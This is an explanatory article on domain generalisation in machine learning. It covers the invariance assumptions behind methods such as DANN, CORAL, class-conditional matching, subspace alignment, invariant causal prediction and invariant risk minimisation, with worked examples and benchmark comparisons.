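# Domain generalisation: what its methods assume, and why they fail when the assumed invariances do not hold

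## What is domain generalisation, and why does it need assumptions?

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a predictive model on labelled data from several sources so that it also works on a source that contributed no data. The sources may be hospitals, cameras, writers, countries or years. For example, a rural clinic may want a diagnostic tool built from the records of large research hospitals, or a conservation project may want to identify animals in pictures from a new camera trap. In both cases labelled examples are plentiful, but none comes from the place where the model will run.

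Models often lose accuracy when they are used somewhere other than where they were developed. In medicine, a scoring function that works well at the centre that developed it can be much less effective at another, because laboratories use different methods and batches of chemicals, and because populations differ in diet, environmental exposure and genes (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026, *Rural Readiness*). The problem was first stated formally in 2011, in work on blood tests. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) describes how an instrument measures the properties of each cell in a patient's blood sample, and a pathologist then separates one cell type from the rest by drawing boundaries on a series of plots. The distribution of these measurements differs somewhat from patient to patient. A laboratory would like to use its archive of hand-sorted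 samples to automate the sorting for a new patient, whose cells nobody has labelled.

### Domains, risk and pooled training

A *domain*, or *environment*, is one source of data with its own joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. Given a prediction rule f and a loss function ℓ that scores each prediction against the true label, the *risk* of f in domain e is its average loss there:

Rₑ(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from domain e.

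If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. For numerical labels, the loss is usually the squared error. Most current models compute f by first turning the input into a *representation* Φ(X), a list of features, and then using a last layer to predict the label from those features. Many domain generalisation methods differ from ordinary training only in the condition they place on Φ.

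Ordinary training here means *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM): pool the data of all N training domains and choose the f with the smallest average training loss,

(1/N) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σⱼ ℓ(f(xᵢⱼ), yᵢⱼ),

where nᵢ is the number of examples from domain i. Pooling makes no use of the record of which example came from where. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that researchers often destroy this record before training starts. The NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of its popular successor, MNIST, shuffled the writers so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixtures. Shuffling makes the test easier to pass, but it also removes the evidence of what changes from one writer to the next.

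### Low risk on which unseen domain?

The goal is low risk on a domain outside the training set, and the literature contains two versions of it. In the worst-case version there is a set of domains that the model might meet, and the aim is to minimise the largest risk in that set:

minimise over f: max Rₑ(f) over all domains e in the set.

In the average version the domains are themselves random draws from some distribution Q, as patients are draws from a population, and the aim is to minimise the expected risk on a new draw:

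minimise over f: E[Rₑ(f)], with e drawn from Q.

Researchers can estimate the average error across domains by holding out several domains and averaging the test errors on them. The worst-case error is harder to estimate, since the worst domain may not be among those researchers have collected.

Neither the average-case nor the worst-case goal suits every purpose. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, point out that a rule with an average error of 0.25 might make no mistakes in three quarters of the domains and always be wrong in the remaining quarter. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, object that worst-case training tends to produce overly conservative rules, which give up accuracy to guard against domains that hardly ever occur. As a compromise, they propose minimising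 the level of risk that a rule stays under in, say, 90 per cent of domains. The worked example below shows that the choice between these goals can reverse the ranking of two models.

Domain generalisation is closely related to *domain adaptation*, where the training data include some data from the target domain, usually inputs without labels. For example, a hospital poses an adaptation problem if it can supply a thousand unlabelled scans before deployment, and a generalisation problem if it supplies none. The original formulation of domain generalisation was closer to adaptation, because its prediction rule takes both an input and the distribution of unlabelled inputs in the target domain, so it can adjust to each new domain, such as a new patient. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) note in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* that most later work dropped the distribution and seeks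 one function of the input alone, which is what the term usually means today.

### How domains differ

A joint distribution factors in two ways, P(X)·P(Y|X) and P(Y)·P(X|Y), and the common names for shifts between domains refer to the factor that changes.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of a model that is trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. If age is among the inputs, and a seventy-year-old with given symptoms has the same chance of disease in both populations, only the mix of patients has changed.

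Under *label shift*, the frequencies of the labels change but the distribution of inputs for each label does not. The standard example, from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), is a pneumonia predictor trained in August and used during an outbreak, when pneumonia is more common but produces the same symptoms. Suppose 80 per cent of people with pneumonia cough and 5 per cent of people without it do. If the share of patients with pneumonia rises from 1 to 10 per cent, the chance that a coughing patient has it rises from 14 to 64 per cent. A change in label frequencies therefore usually changes the right prediction for a given input.

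That last effect is called *posterior drift*, meaning that the distribution of the label given the input differs between domains. It can also occur without any change in frequencies or symptoms. Zhu and colleagues give the example of language tasks, where one annotator marks a sentence as offensive and another marks the same sentence as harmless. If each annotator is a domain, no single function of the sentence can match both annotators' labels.

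Real shifts are seldom of a single type, and Butler and colleagues judge mixtures to be more common than not in healthcare. They describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The investigators see that the inputs have a different distribution and apply the usual remedy for covariate shift, giving more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones, but it hardly helps. Calibrating the instruments would have worked, because the second hospital uses different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient.

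### Why training data alone cannot settle the matter

An extreme form of a thought experiment used by Arjovsky and colleagues shows why assumptions are unavoidable. Suppose that every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. One rule classifies by the shape of the animal, another by the colour of the ground. Both are right on every training picture, so those pictures alone can't determine which rule to use for a cow on a beach, where the two disagree.

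Two possible target domains might both consist of such mixed pictures. In the first the labels follow the animal, and in the second they follow the ground, perhaps because the labellers there sort pictures by habitat. The training data are the same in either case, so any learning procedure must output the same rule f. Each answer that f gives on a mixed picture is right in one target and wrong in the other. Its two error rates therefore add up to 1, and f does no better than a coin toss in at least one target, however many pictures the training domains supply.

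We can fairly call the second target far-fetched, but only because we know how people label pictures, and that knowledge did not come from the training set. It is an assumption about how the target relates to the training domains, which is the kind of assumption we need according to the argument.

The same thing happens with numerical labels and with less artificial targets. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, consider shifts that carry the inputs outside their training range. Suppose the true relation between input and label may be any continuous function. Then for every candidate rule and every number c, some model of the world fits the training distribution exactly but makes the rule's worst-case squared error at least c higher than the best attainable. Even knowing the function perfectly inside the training range does not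 help, because the function can bend in any direction outside it. Generalisation becomes possible for a wide class of shifts if the function is restricted to continue as a straight line beyond the data.

Unlabelled target data do not remove the difficulty either. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied learners that have labelled training data and a sample of target inputs. They examined three assumptions: that the two input distributions are similar, that some rule in the learner's class has low error in both domains, and that covariate shift holds. If either of the first two is missing, the other two do not guarantee success. They also constructed pairs of tasks that look identical in the training data, but where reweighting the training examples towards the target greatly improves the result on one and ruins it on the other.

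Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu give a guarantee that needs no assumption about the target. It requires only that the learned rule do about as well on the target as the worst of the rules with low error on every observed domain. The guarantee is strong when all of those rules work on the target. But in the cows and camels example, one of them classifies by the ground, so the guarantee is useless.

### Invariance, stability, sufficiency and coverage

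The methods of domain generalisation get past this obstacle by assuming three things, usually together.

The first is an *invariance assumption*: some named distribution is the same in every domain. It may be the distribution of the features Φ(X), of the features given the label, or of the label given the features. To see how these differ, suppose Φ records only the shape of the animal in pictures from two countries. The distribution of Φ(X) is the same in both only if cows and camels appear in the same proportions. The distribution of Φ(X) given Y is the same if each animal looks the same in both countries, however common it is. The distribution of Y given Φ(X) is the same if a given shape indicates a cow equally reliably in both. An *invariant feature* has the same relation to the label in every domain considered, while an *environmental feature*, often called spurious, has a relation to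 the label that varies. In the original thought experiment, 80 per cent of the cows in one country stand on green pasture and 90 per cent in the other. This difference shows that the background is an environmental feature, and pooling the two sets of pictures hides it.

The second assumption is a *stability assumption*, that what is equal across the training domains will also be equal in the deployment domain. If 85 per cent of the cows in both countries had been pictured on pasture, the background would have looked as dependable as the shape, but a classifier that relied on it could have failed on cows pictured on a beach. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2026) state more generally, in *Abduction—Deduction Entanglement*, that the invariances connecting the training domains to a target are not identifiable from the training data. Comparing training domains can reveal which relations vary among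 them, but cannot guarantee that the others will hold in a new domain.

The third, the *sufficiency assumption*, is that the features the method keeps contain enough information to predict the label well. A representation can easily be invariant without meeting this assumption. For example, one that maps every picture to the same constant has the same distribution in all domains, but it is useless for prediction. A representation that keeps only the number of legs is also equally reliable in every domain, but it cannot distinguish cows from camels.

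All three depend in practice on *domain coverage*, meaning that the training domains are numerous and varied enough to reveal which features vary. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that two random halves of one dataset do not serve as two domains, because both follow the same distribution. Splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable creates differences, but it can also create spurious correlations and break the invariance being sought. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) define a demanding version of coverage, in which the training domains together contain every combination of invariant and environmental features, such as cows and camels on every kind of ground. Under their other assumptions, a rule that is optimal in each training domain is then optimal in every domain. They add that nobody can verify this condition from a handful of training domains, which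 is all that most projects have.

### A worked example with two features

A small regression problem from Arjovsky and colleagues allows one to calculate what an invariant rule costs and what it buys. They use it to motivate invariant risk minimisation, a training objective that seeks features on which one classifier is optimal in every training domain. The data arise as follows, where N(0, v) stands for a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance v, and X₁, U and V are independent:

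- X₁ ~ N(0, σ²)
- Y = X₁ + U, with U ~ N(0, σ²)
- X₂ = Y + V, with V ~ N(0, 1)

X₁ causes the label Y, which causes X₂. For example, X₁ could be exposure to a pollutant, Y the severity of a disease, and X₂ the reading of a monitor. The two training domains have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20.

Least squares looks for the weights a and b that minimise the mean of (Y − aX₁ − bX₂)². Setting the derivatives to zero gives

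- a·E[X₁²] + b·E[X₁X₂] = E[X₁Y]
- a·E[X₁X₂] + b·E[X₂²] = E[X₂Y]

In this model E[X₁²], E[X₁X₂] and E[X₁Y] all equal σ², while E[X₂²] = 2σ² + 1 and E[X₂Y] = 2σ². The first equation reduces to a + b = 1, and the second then gives a = 1/(σ² + 1) and b = σ²/(σ² + 1). The weights a and b therefore depend on the domain. They are 1/11 and 10/11 in the first domain, and 1/21 and 20/21 in the second. Pooling equal amounts of data averages the expectations, which is the same as setting σ² = 15, so ERM puts weight 1/16 on X₁ and 15/16 on X₂.

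Regressing Y on X₁ alone gives a weight of 1 in every domain, because the mean of Y given X₁ is X₁ for any σ². The invariant rule is therefore to predict Y to be X₁. Only the mean is invariant, since the spread of Y around it grows with σ².

In the domain with σ² = 10, the pooled rule misses Y by U/16 − 15V/16, so its mean squared error is (10 + 225)/256, or about 0.92. The rule "predict X₁" misses by U, so its mean squared error is 10, about eleven times as large. Its error is larger because it leaves out the monitor reading, which is a close copy of the label.

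If the deployment domain keeps σ² = 10 and changes only the equation for X₂, the invariant rule's mean squared error stays at 10, because the rule does not use X₂. The pooled rule does worse. If X₂ becomes pure noise, X₂ = V, its error is 15X₁/16 + U − 15V/16, with a mean square of (2250 + 2560 + 225)/256 ≈ 19.7. If the relation reverses, so that X₂ = −Y + V, its error is 30X₁/16 + 31U/16 − 15V/16, with a mean square of (9000 + 9610 + 225)/256 ≈ 73.6.

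| Deployment domain (σ² = 10) | Error of pooled rule | Error of "predict X₁" |
|---|---|---|
| X₂ = Y + noise, as in training | 0.92 | 10 |
| X₂ = independent noise | 19.7 | 10 |
| X₂ = −Y + noise | 73.6 | 10 |

The invariant rule is therefore less accurate in the training domains, and more accurate only under certain fairly large shifts. If X₂ = cY + V, the pooled rule is more accurate for every c between about 0.31 and 1.75, so the monitor could lose two thirds of its sensitivity before the invariant rule became more accurate. If σ² alone changes, the pooled rule is less accurate only when σ² drops below about 0.88, which is far from both training values.

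The training data contain little sign of a reversal. The weight on X₂ is 0.91 in one domain and 0.95 in the other, a difference that an analyst could easily mistake for sampling error. The distribution of X₂ given Y is exactly the same in both domains, so a method that assumes invariance of the features given the label would accept X₂. Stability is the assumption that fails in the second and third rows of the table.

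In the monitor example, ignoring X₂ reduces accuracy in the training domain because X₂, as an effect of the label, carries information about U that X₁ lacks. This loss does not always occur. In Vuong and colleagues' model, the environmental features correlate with the label only because both vary with the domain. They add no information about the label once the invariant features are known, so one rule can be optimal in every domain. Whether a real problem resembles their model or the monitor example depends on how the data were generated.

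The worst-case and average versions of the goal also favour different rules in this example. Arjovsky and colleagues take the worst case over a very broad set of domains, including one in which X₂ is fixed at a million. They exclude changes to the mean of Y given X₁, since arbitrary changes to the label's equation would make prediction impossible. Over that set, "predict X₁" is the only rule with a finite worst-case risk. Someone who cares about average error, and who expects the ordinary σ² = 10 domain most of the time and a reversed one occasionally, would prefer the pooled rule, because its expected error stays below 10 as long as reversals make up less than one deployment in eight.

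## When does matching feature distributions across domains help or hurt?

The pooled rule in the monitor example failed because it relied on a reading whose relation to the label later changed. A popular way to prevent such failures is to train a model whose features have the same distribution in every domain, so that its last layer cannot use differences between domains. This approach, called *representation alignment*, came from domain adaptation, and its methods differ mainly in how they measure whether two sets of features match.

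### How the methods work

The best-known method is the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), which Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) describe in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. It has three parts. A feature extractor computes Φ(X), a label predictor estimates Y from Φ(X), and a domain classifier estimates from Φ(X) which domain the input came from. The two classifiers each learn to reduce their own loss, while the feature extractor learns to reduce

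label loss − w × domain loss.

Training therefore changes the features to make the label easier to predict and the domain harder to predict, and the weight w sets the trade-off. A *gradient reversal layer* between the extractor and the domain classifier makes this easy to implement. It leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass. Ideally, by the end of training, the domain classifier can do no better than guess.

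Ganin and colleagues illustrated DANN with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each label. The target data were the same crescents, unlabelled and rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network misclassified some of the rotated points, while DANN classified them all correctly. Its domain classifier compared the training domain with the target. In domain generalisation there are no target data, so the classifier can only compare the training domains with one another.

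Other methods replace the domain classifier with a formula. CORAL penalises differences in the means and covariances of the features, according to *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which introduced the DomainBed benchmark. Two distributions can have the same means and covariances and still differ. For example, a feature that is 1 or −1 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as a standard normal one. Methods based on the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) use a kernel, a function that scores how similar two feature vectors are. They compare the average similarity between vectors from the same domain with the average similarity between vectors from different domains. With a suitable kernel, the discrepancy is zero only if the distributions are identical.

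The class-conditional version of DANN, CDANN, makes these comparisons separately for each label.

Wang, Loog and van Gemert (2020), in *Respecting Domain Relations*, state the two invariance assumptions formally:

- DANN and MMD assume that P(Φ(X)) is the same in every domain. CORAL assumes this for the means and covariances only.
- CDANN assumes that P(Φ(X) | Y = y) is the same in every domain, for each label y.

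### The bound behind the idea

Ganin and colleagues derive their method from a theorem that Shai Ben-David and co-authors proved in 2006. Let S be a labelled domain, T the target, and f any rule in the class of rules under consideration. Leaving out terms that shrink as the samples grow, the theorem states that

R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + d + λ*.

Here d measures how far apart the two input distributions are. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree in S and how often they disagree in T. The last term, λ*, is the error of the best joint classifier, which is the smallest R_S + R_T that any single rule in the class attains.

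To prove the bound, let f* be the best joint classifier. f can be wrong in T only where f* is wrong or where the two disagree, so R_T(f) is at most R_T(f*) plus their rate of disagreement in T. Their rate of disagreement in T exceeds that in S by at most d. They can disagree in S only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most R_S(f) + R_S(f*). Combining these inequalities gives R_T(f) ≤ R_S(f) + d + R_S(f*) + R_T(f*).

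Ordinary training reduces R_S(f). The theorem also applies to rules that take Φ(X) as input, so alignment reduces d. Neither training nor alignment reduces λ*, which depends on the target labels. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows with a one-dimensional example that alignment can increase λ*. Inputs in S are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2. Inputs in T are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. The rule "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" is perfect in both, so λ* = 0.

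Now let Φ add 1 to the inputs from S and subtract 1 from those from T. Both sets of features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly. But label 1 now lies above 1/2 in S and below 1/2 in T. Any prediction at a given point is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so a rule's error rates in the two domains add up to 1. A different Φ, which still adds 1 to inputs from S but sends each input x from T to 2 − x, matches the distributions just as well and allows perfect prediction in both domains. Without target labels, we cannot tell from the data which Φ is better.

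In domain generalisation, all the matched domains have labels, so a Φ that reversed the labels in one of them would produce a high training loss. But the deployment domain is not matched, and both d and λ* are unknown for it, so applying the bound there requires the stability assumption.

### What happens when label frequencies differ?

Matching P(Φ(X)) has a cost that anyone can calculate before training. Suppose 50 per cent of patients at hospital A have a disease and 90 per cent at hospital B, and that the features match perfectly. The model then gives a positive prediction for the same share p of patients at both hospitals. At A its error rate is at least |p − 0.5|, since any surplus or shortage of positive predictions consists of mistakes. At B it is at least |0.9 − p|. Therefore

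R_A + R_B ≥ |p − 0.5| + |0.9 − p| ≥ 0.4.

The two error rates must sum to at least 40 percentage points. The model could be perfect at A and wrong for 40 per cent of patients at B, or wrong for 20 per cent at each. This bound holds even if the inputs reveal the disease with certainty, because a feature that equals the label would be positive for 50 per cent of patients at A and 90 per cent at B, and alignment removes that kind of difference.

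If the matching is imperfect, the shares of positive predictions can differ by some amount δ, and the minimum falls to 0.4 − δ. Vuong and colleagues give a general form of this inequality, in which the distance between the label distributions is at most the distance between the feature distributions plus the two losses. Zhao and colleagues' original version uses the Jensen–Shannon distance d_JS, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap:

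R_A + R_B ≥ ½ (d_JS(labels) − d_JS(features))²,

provided that the labels are at least as far apart as the features. For frequencies of 50 and 90 per cent, d_JS(labels) is about 0.38, so with perfect matching this version guarantees only about 7 points of error. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not necessarily the tightest.

When label frequencies differ between domains, better alignment raises the minimum possible joint error, but a model whose error is far above that minimum can still improve. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) therefore goes too far when it concludes from a bound of this kind that better alignment means a worse joint error. Zhao and colleagues saw both effects when they trained DANN on four pairs of digit collections with different digit frequencies. Accuracy on the target rose rapidly in fewer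 than ten iterations, then gradually declined while accuracy on the training domain kept rising. The decline fits the theory, though matching the wrong digits with each other could also have caused it.

### Lost information and wrong features

Alignment can also discard information that is equally useful in every domain. Suppose the only input is whether a patient is over 65. At both hospitals A and B, 80 per cent of older patients and 20 per cent of younger ones have the disease, but older patients make up 50 per cent of patients at A and 90 per cent at B. This is covariate shift, and the rule "older means ill" is wrong for 20 per cent of patients at both hospitals. But any feature that distinguishes old from young has a different distribution at A and B, so perfect matching leaves only a constant, which satisfies the invariance assumption but violates the sufficiency assumption. The best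 constant answer, "ill", is wrong for 50 per cent of patients at A and 26 per cent at B.

Real models have more inputs, and the penalty has a finite weight, so the loss is usually partial. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that domain invariance is too strict a requirement, particularly when the domains overlap, and gives examples where ERM on the source data alone does better. Wang and colleagues illustrate the same point with three domains whose feature distributions differ both overall and within each class, but where one threshold separates the classes in all three.

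Alignment can also keep the wrong features. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines a *label-flipping feature* as one whose correlation with a label is positive in one domain and negative in the other. Such a feature can have the same overall distribution in both domains, so a method that compares only overall distributions may select it.

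Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) give evidence in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* that matching feature distributions can help or hurt. They gave each alignment method unlabelled target images and tuned it on a small labelled target sample, which is more target data than a domain generalisation method would have. The digit tasks below used 100 unlabelled images of each digit. In Waterbirds, a model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the target contains only waterbirds on land backgrounds. In CelebA, it must recognise blond hair, and the target contains only blond men. Both combinations are missing from the source data.

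| Target accuracy (%) | ERM | DANN | CORAL | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN → MNIST (digits) | 59.6 | 66.0 | 75.4 | 50.0 |
| MNIST → USPS (digits) | 63.4 | 82.0 | 90.4 | 63.3 |
| USPS → MNIST (digits) | 60.4 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 57.6 |
| Waterbirds | 48.4 | 35.8 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| CelebA | 35.5 | 23.5 | 31.7 | 27.7 |

DANN and CORAL help considerably with the digits, where the collections differ in style and the target sample contains equal numbers of each digit. DANN loses about 12 points on each of the other two tasks. Kim and colleagues explain that matching often aligns the background or the person's sex instead of the bird or the hair. The label frequencies would be enough to lower accuracy by themselves, since every target image has the same label while the source labels vary. These experiments cannot separate the two causes. The amount of target data also matters. With only ten unlabelled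 images per digit, DANN's accuracy on USPS → MNIST fell to 51.1 per cent, well below ERM's.

### What does matching within each class repair?

Class-conditional matching removes the conflict with label frequencies. A feature that equals the disease label has the same distribution among ill patients at both hospitals, and among healthy ones, whether the disease affects 50 or 90 per cent of patients. Class-conditional matching also rules out the reversed Φ in Zhao and colleagues' example, because the features with label 1 lie in different halves of the interval in the two domains.

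If the assumption also holds in the deployment domain, a model that makes no errors on the training domains will make none there either, as Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*. This is because the features of each class are distributed as they were in training, where the classifier was always right. For an imperfect model, the error rate within each class carries over, but the overall rate depends on how common each class is. A model that misses 20 per cent of ill patients and misdiagnoses 5 per cent of healthy ones is wrong 12.5 per cent of the time where half the patients are ill, and 18.5 per cent of the time where nine tenths are. The best decision threshold also changes, because P(Y | Φ(X)) depends on these proportions too. Wu and colleagues correct for this with unlabelled inputs from the target domain, which are not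 available in domain generalisation.

CDANN's class-conditional matching also excludes age, because among patients with the disease, 80 per cent are over 65 at A and 97 per cent at B. Whether a feature meets CDANN's assumption depends largely on the direction of causation. Wu and colleagues explain that features with a stable distribution given the label arise naturally when the label causes them, as a disease causes symptoms, and nothing else about them changes between domains. Risk factors such as age instead contribute to the disease.

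In the monitor example, a method that matched features given the label, severity Y, would keep the monitor reading X₂ but drop the exposure X₁, because the variance of X₁ given Y is σ²/2, which is 5 in one training domain and 10 in the other. Yet exposure is the feature whose relation to the label stays the same when the monitor changes.

Even where the assumption suits the problem, a method can only enforce it on the training domains. Galstyan and colleagues tested the effect of this limit on a version of Colored MNIST in which each domain has its own randomly chosen colour for each digit. All the algorithms they tried, including plain ERM, produced features that matched across the training domains. But features from an unseen domain remained distinguishable from these, and the error rate there was usually above 80 per cent. A network can make features match across the training domains by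 memorising what each colour means in each one, which does not help with new colours. Only a method that penalises statistical dependence between features and domain avoided this failure. At the right penalty strength, its features matched in the unseen domain too, and its error rate there fell to 9 per cent, the same as in training. A stronger penalty made the features collapse and raised the training error.

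Galstyan and colleagues found no correlation between how well features matched across hospitals and the error on unseen hospitals in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals designed to have no label shift. As training made the hospitals harder to tell apart, the features often became less useful for detecting tumours at the unseen ones, though they leave open whether invariance itself was the cause. Fixed features from a pretrained network still clearly distinguished the hospitals, yet an ERM classifier trained on them had an error rate of 7.7 per cent on the test hospital, compared with 28.7 per cent for a network trained from scratch with ERM. Pretraining may account for much of that gap, but the result shows that a model can generalise well without matched features.

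### Matching among inputs with the same prediction

Vuong and colleagues respond to these problems with a narrower kind of matching, *subspace representation alignment* (SRA). It groups inputs by the label probabilities the model predicts for them, and matches features across domains only within each group. If the model is optimal in every training domain, a prediction of 80 per cent is right 80 per cent of the time in each. The label frequencies within a group are then equal across domains, so the lower bound no longer implies any error.

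In the case with frequencies of 50 and 90 per cent, a perfect classifier would put all the ill patients in one group and all the healthy ones in another. The hospitals would then differ only in the sizes of the groups, which SRA does not change. In the covariate shift example, SRA also preserves age, whereas CDANN does not. Older patients all get a prediction of 80 per cent and younger ones 20 per cent, so age does not vary within a group and SRA has no age differences to remove.

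The weak point is the condition that the model is already optimal in every training domain. In the monitor example, no rule that uses both features satisfies this condition. In the cows and camels example, a classifier that uses only the ground does satisfy it, and matching within its groups does not stop it from relying on the ground. SRA therefore still depends on domain coverage.

Vuong and colleagues compared the methods on five image collections from DomainBed, each time testing on a domain left out of training. They list ERM's score on VLCS, a set of photographs from four sources, as 73.5, but their average of 63.3 is consistent only with 77.5. *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation* (2023) also reports 77.5, and the table here uses that value.

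| Accuracy (%) | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| DANN | 78.6 | 83.6 | 65.9 | 46.7 | 38.3 | 62.6 |
| CDANN | 77.5 | 82.6 | 65.8 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 62.0 |
| SRA | 76.4 | 86.3 | 66.4 | 49.5 | 44.5 | 64.6 |

On average, DANN and CDANN do slightly worse than ERM, and SRA does 1.3 points better. SRA has the lowest accuracy of the four methods on VLCS, although Vuong and colleagues write that it beats the others on all the datasets. Nearly all of SRA's advantage over ERM comes from TerraIncognita, which contains camera-trap pictures, and DomainNet, which contains photographs, drawings and other styles.

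The gain on TerraIncognita fits the theory, since its domains have very different label frequencies, as Galstyan and colleagues note. But the theory also implies that DANN should do worse than ERM there, and DANN is 0.6 points ahead. A difference of about a point can come from tuning. On VLCS, *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation* lists accuracies for DANN from 76.9 to 79.7 per cent, depending on which data researchers use to choose its settings.

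These results support the claim that matching within groups hurts less than matching whole domains. They are weaker evidence that label frequencies are the reason, because testing that would take an experiment that varied only those frequencies. The same pattern appears when Vuong and colleagues add each method to SWAD, which averages a model's weights over the course of training. SWAD alone reaches 66.9 per cent, already higher than SRA alone. Adding DANN or CDANN leaves it almost unchanged at 66.8, and adding SRA raises it to 67.9.

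## What do invariant prediction and invariant risk minimisation assume?

In the monitor example, matching features within each class would drop the exposure X₁, even though a given exposure leads to the same average severity in every domain. Methods based on *invariant prediction* look for this kind of stability in how the label depends on the features, and allow the distribution of the features themselves to change.

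### Invariant causal prediction

The idea comes from causal inference. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, consider domains that differ because something has changed the inputs, while nothing has interfered with the process that produces the label. The distribution of the label given all its direct causes is then the same everywhere. Formally, they assume that there is a set S of inputs such that, in every domain,

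Y = g(X_S, ε), where ε is independent of X_S.

Here X_S is the inputs in S, and ε is noise. The function g and the distribution of ε must be the same in every domain, but the inputs can have any distribution.

The direct causes of the label form such a set if the way they determine the label is the same in every domain. A set that omits some of these causes may not be invariant. For example, suppose a disease depends on age and smoking, but a model uses only age. The risk at a given age then differs between domains if the proportion of people that age who smoke differs. A set that includes effects of the label may not be invariant either, because the relationship between the label and an effect can change, as it does for the reading X₂ when a hospital changes its monitors.

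*Invariant causal prediction* (ICP) fits a regression on each subset of the inputs and tests whether the coefficients and the distribution of the errors are the same in all domains. It then reports only the inputs common to every subset that passes. If each test wrongly rejects an invariant set at most 5 per cent of the time, then S passes with probability at least 95 per cent, and whenever S passes, the reported inputs all belong to S.

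This guarantee makes ICP conservative. With only one domain, even the empty set passes, so ICP returns no inputs. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the answer is often still empty with several domains. The search also needs a lot of computation when there are many inputs, since 20 inputs have about a million subsets.

For prediction, it matters more which sets pass than which inputs they share. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, shows that, with unlimited data, the sets that pass are exactly those that contain all the direct causes and none of the label's direct or indirect effects. They may contain other variables as well, but these add no information once the direct causes are known. The result needs two conditions on the domains:

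- For any set that includes an effect of the label, the distribution of the label given that set differs between at least two domains.
- The same is true of any set that omits a direct cause.

Domains can meet one condition without the other. Data from two hospitals with different monitors but identical patient populations can show that the monitor reading is unstable, but not that a model lacks information on smoking. Domain coverage therefore depends on what differs between the domains as well as how many there are.

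ICP's assumption about noise is also demanding. It fails in the monitor example, where the errors of the rule "predict X₁" have a variance of 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. With a hundred examples from each domain, the tests would usually reject X₁ alone because of this difference. They would usually accept X₂ alone and the pair X₁ and X₂, whose regressions look almost the same in both domains. ICP would then report the monitor reading as a cause of the disease.

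### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to relax this assumption about noise and to work with images. No single pixel causes the label "cow", so choosing a subset of the inputs makes little sense for images, and IRM learns a representation Φ instead. Arjovsky and colleagues say that Φ *elicits an invariant predictor* across a set of domains if the same final layer w, applied to Φ, is optimal in every domain.

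In the monitor example, Φ = X₁ meets this definition because the best weight on X₁ is 1 in every domain. Φ = (X₁, X₂) fails it because the best weights on the two features differ between the training domains.

IRM looks for the most accurate predictor that meets the definition. Writing w∘Φ for the model that applies w to the features, the problem is to

minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ),

subject to: in every training domain e, no other last layer v gives a lower risk Rₑ(v∘Φ).

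The problem has two levels, because checking the constraint for one candidate Φ means solving a separate minimisation in each domain. That is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. The result is IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Its terms have the following meanings:

- **Φ** is now the whole model, and its output is the prediction.
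- **Rₑ(Φ)** is the ordinary training loss in domain e.
- **w** is a single number that multiplies the output. It stands in for the last layer and always equals 1.
- **The gradient** measures how fast the risk changes as w moves away from 1. If it is zero, no rescaling of the predictions would reduce the risk in that domain.
- **λ** sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0, IRMv1 is ERM with each domain given equal weight.

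For the squared loss, the gradient is 2E[Φ(X)(Φ(X) − Y)]. For a rule aX₁ + bX₂ in the monitor example, it is zero when

σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0.

This can hold for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if b = 0 and a² = a. That leaves only two rules, "predict X₁" and "always predict 0". The first has the lower training loss, so IRMv1 selects it if the penalty is strong enough. With unlimited data, the two training domains are therefore enough to identify the invariant rule, even though they look very similar.

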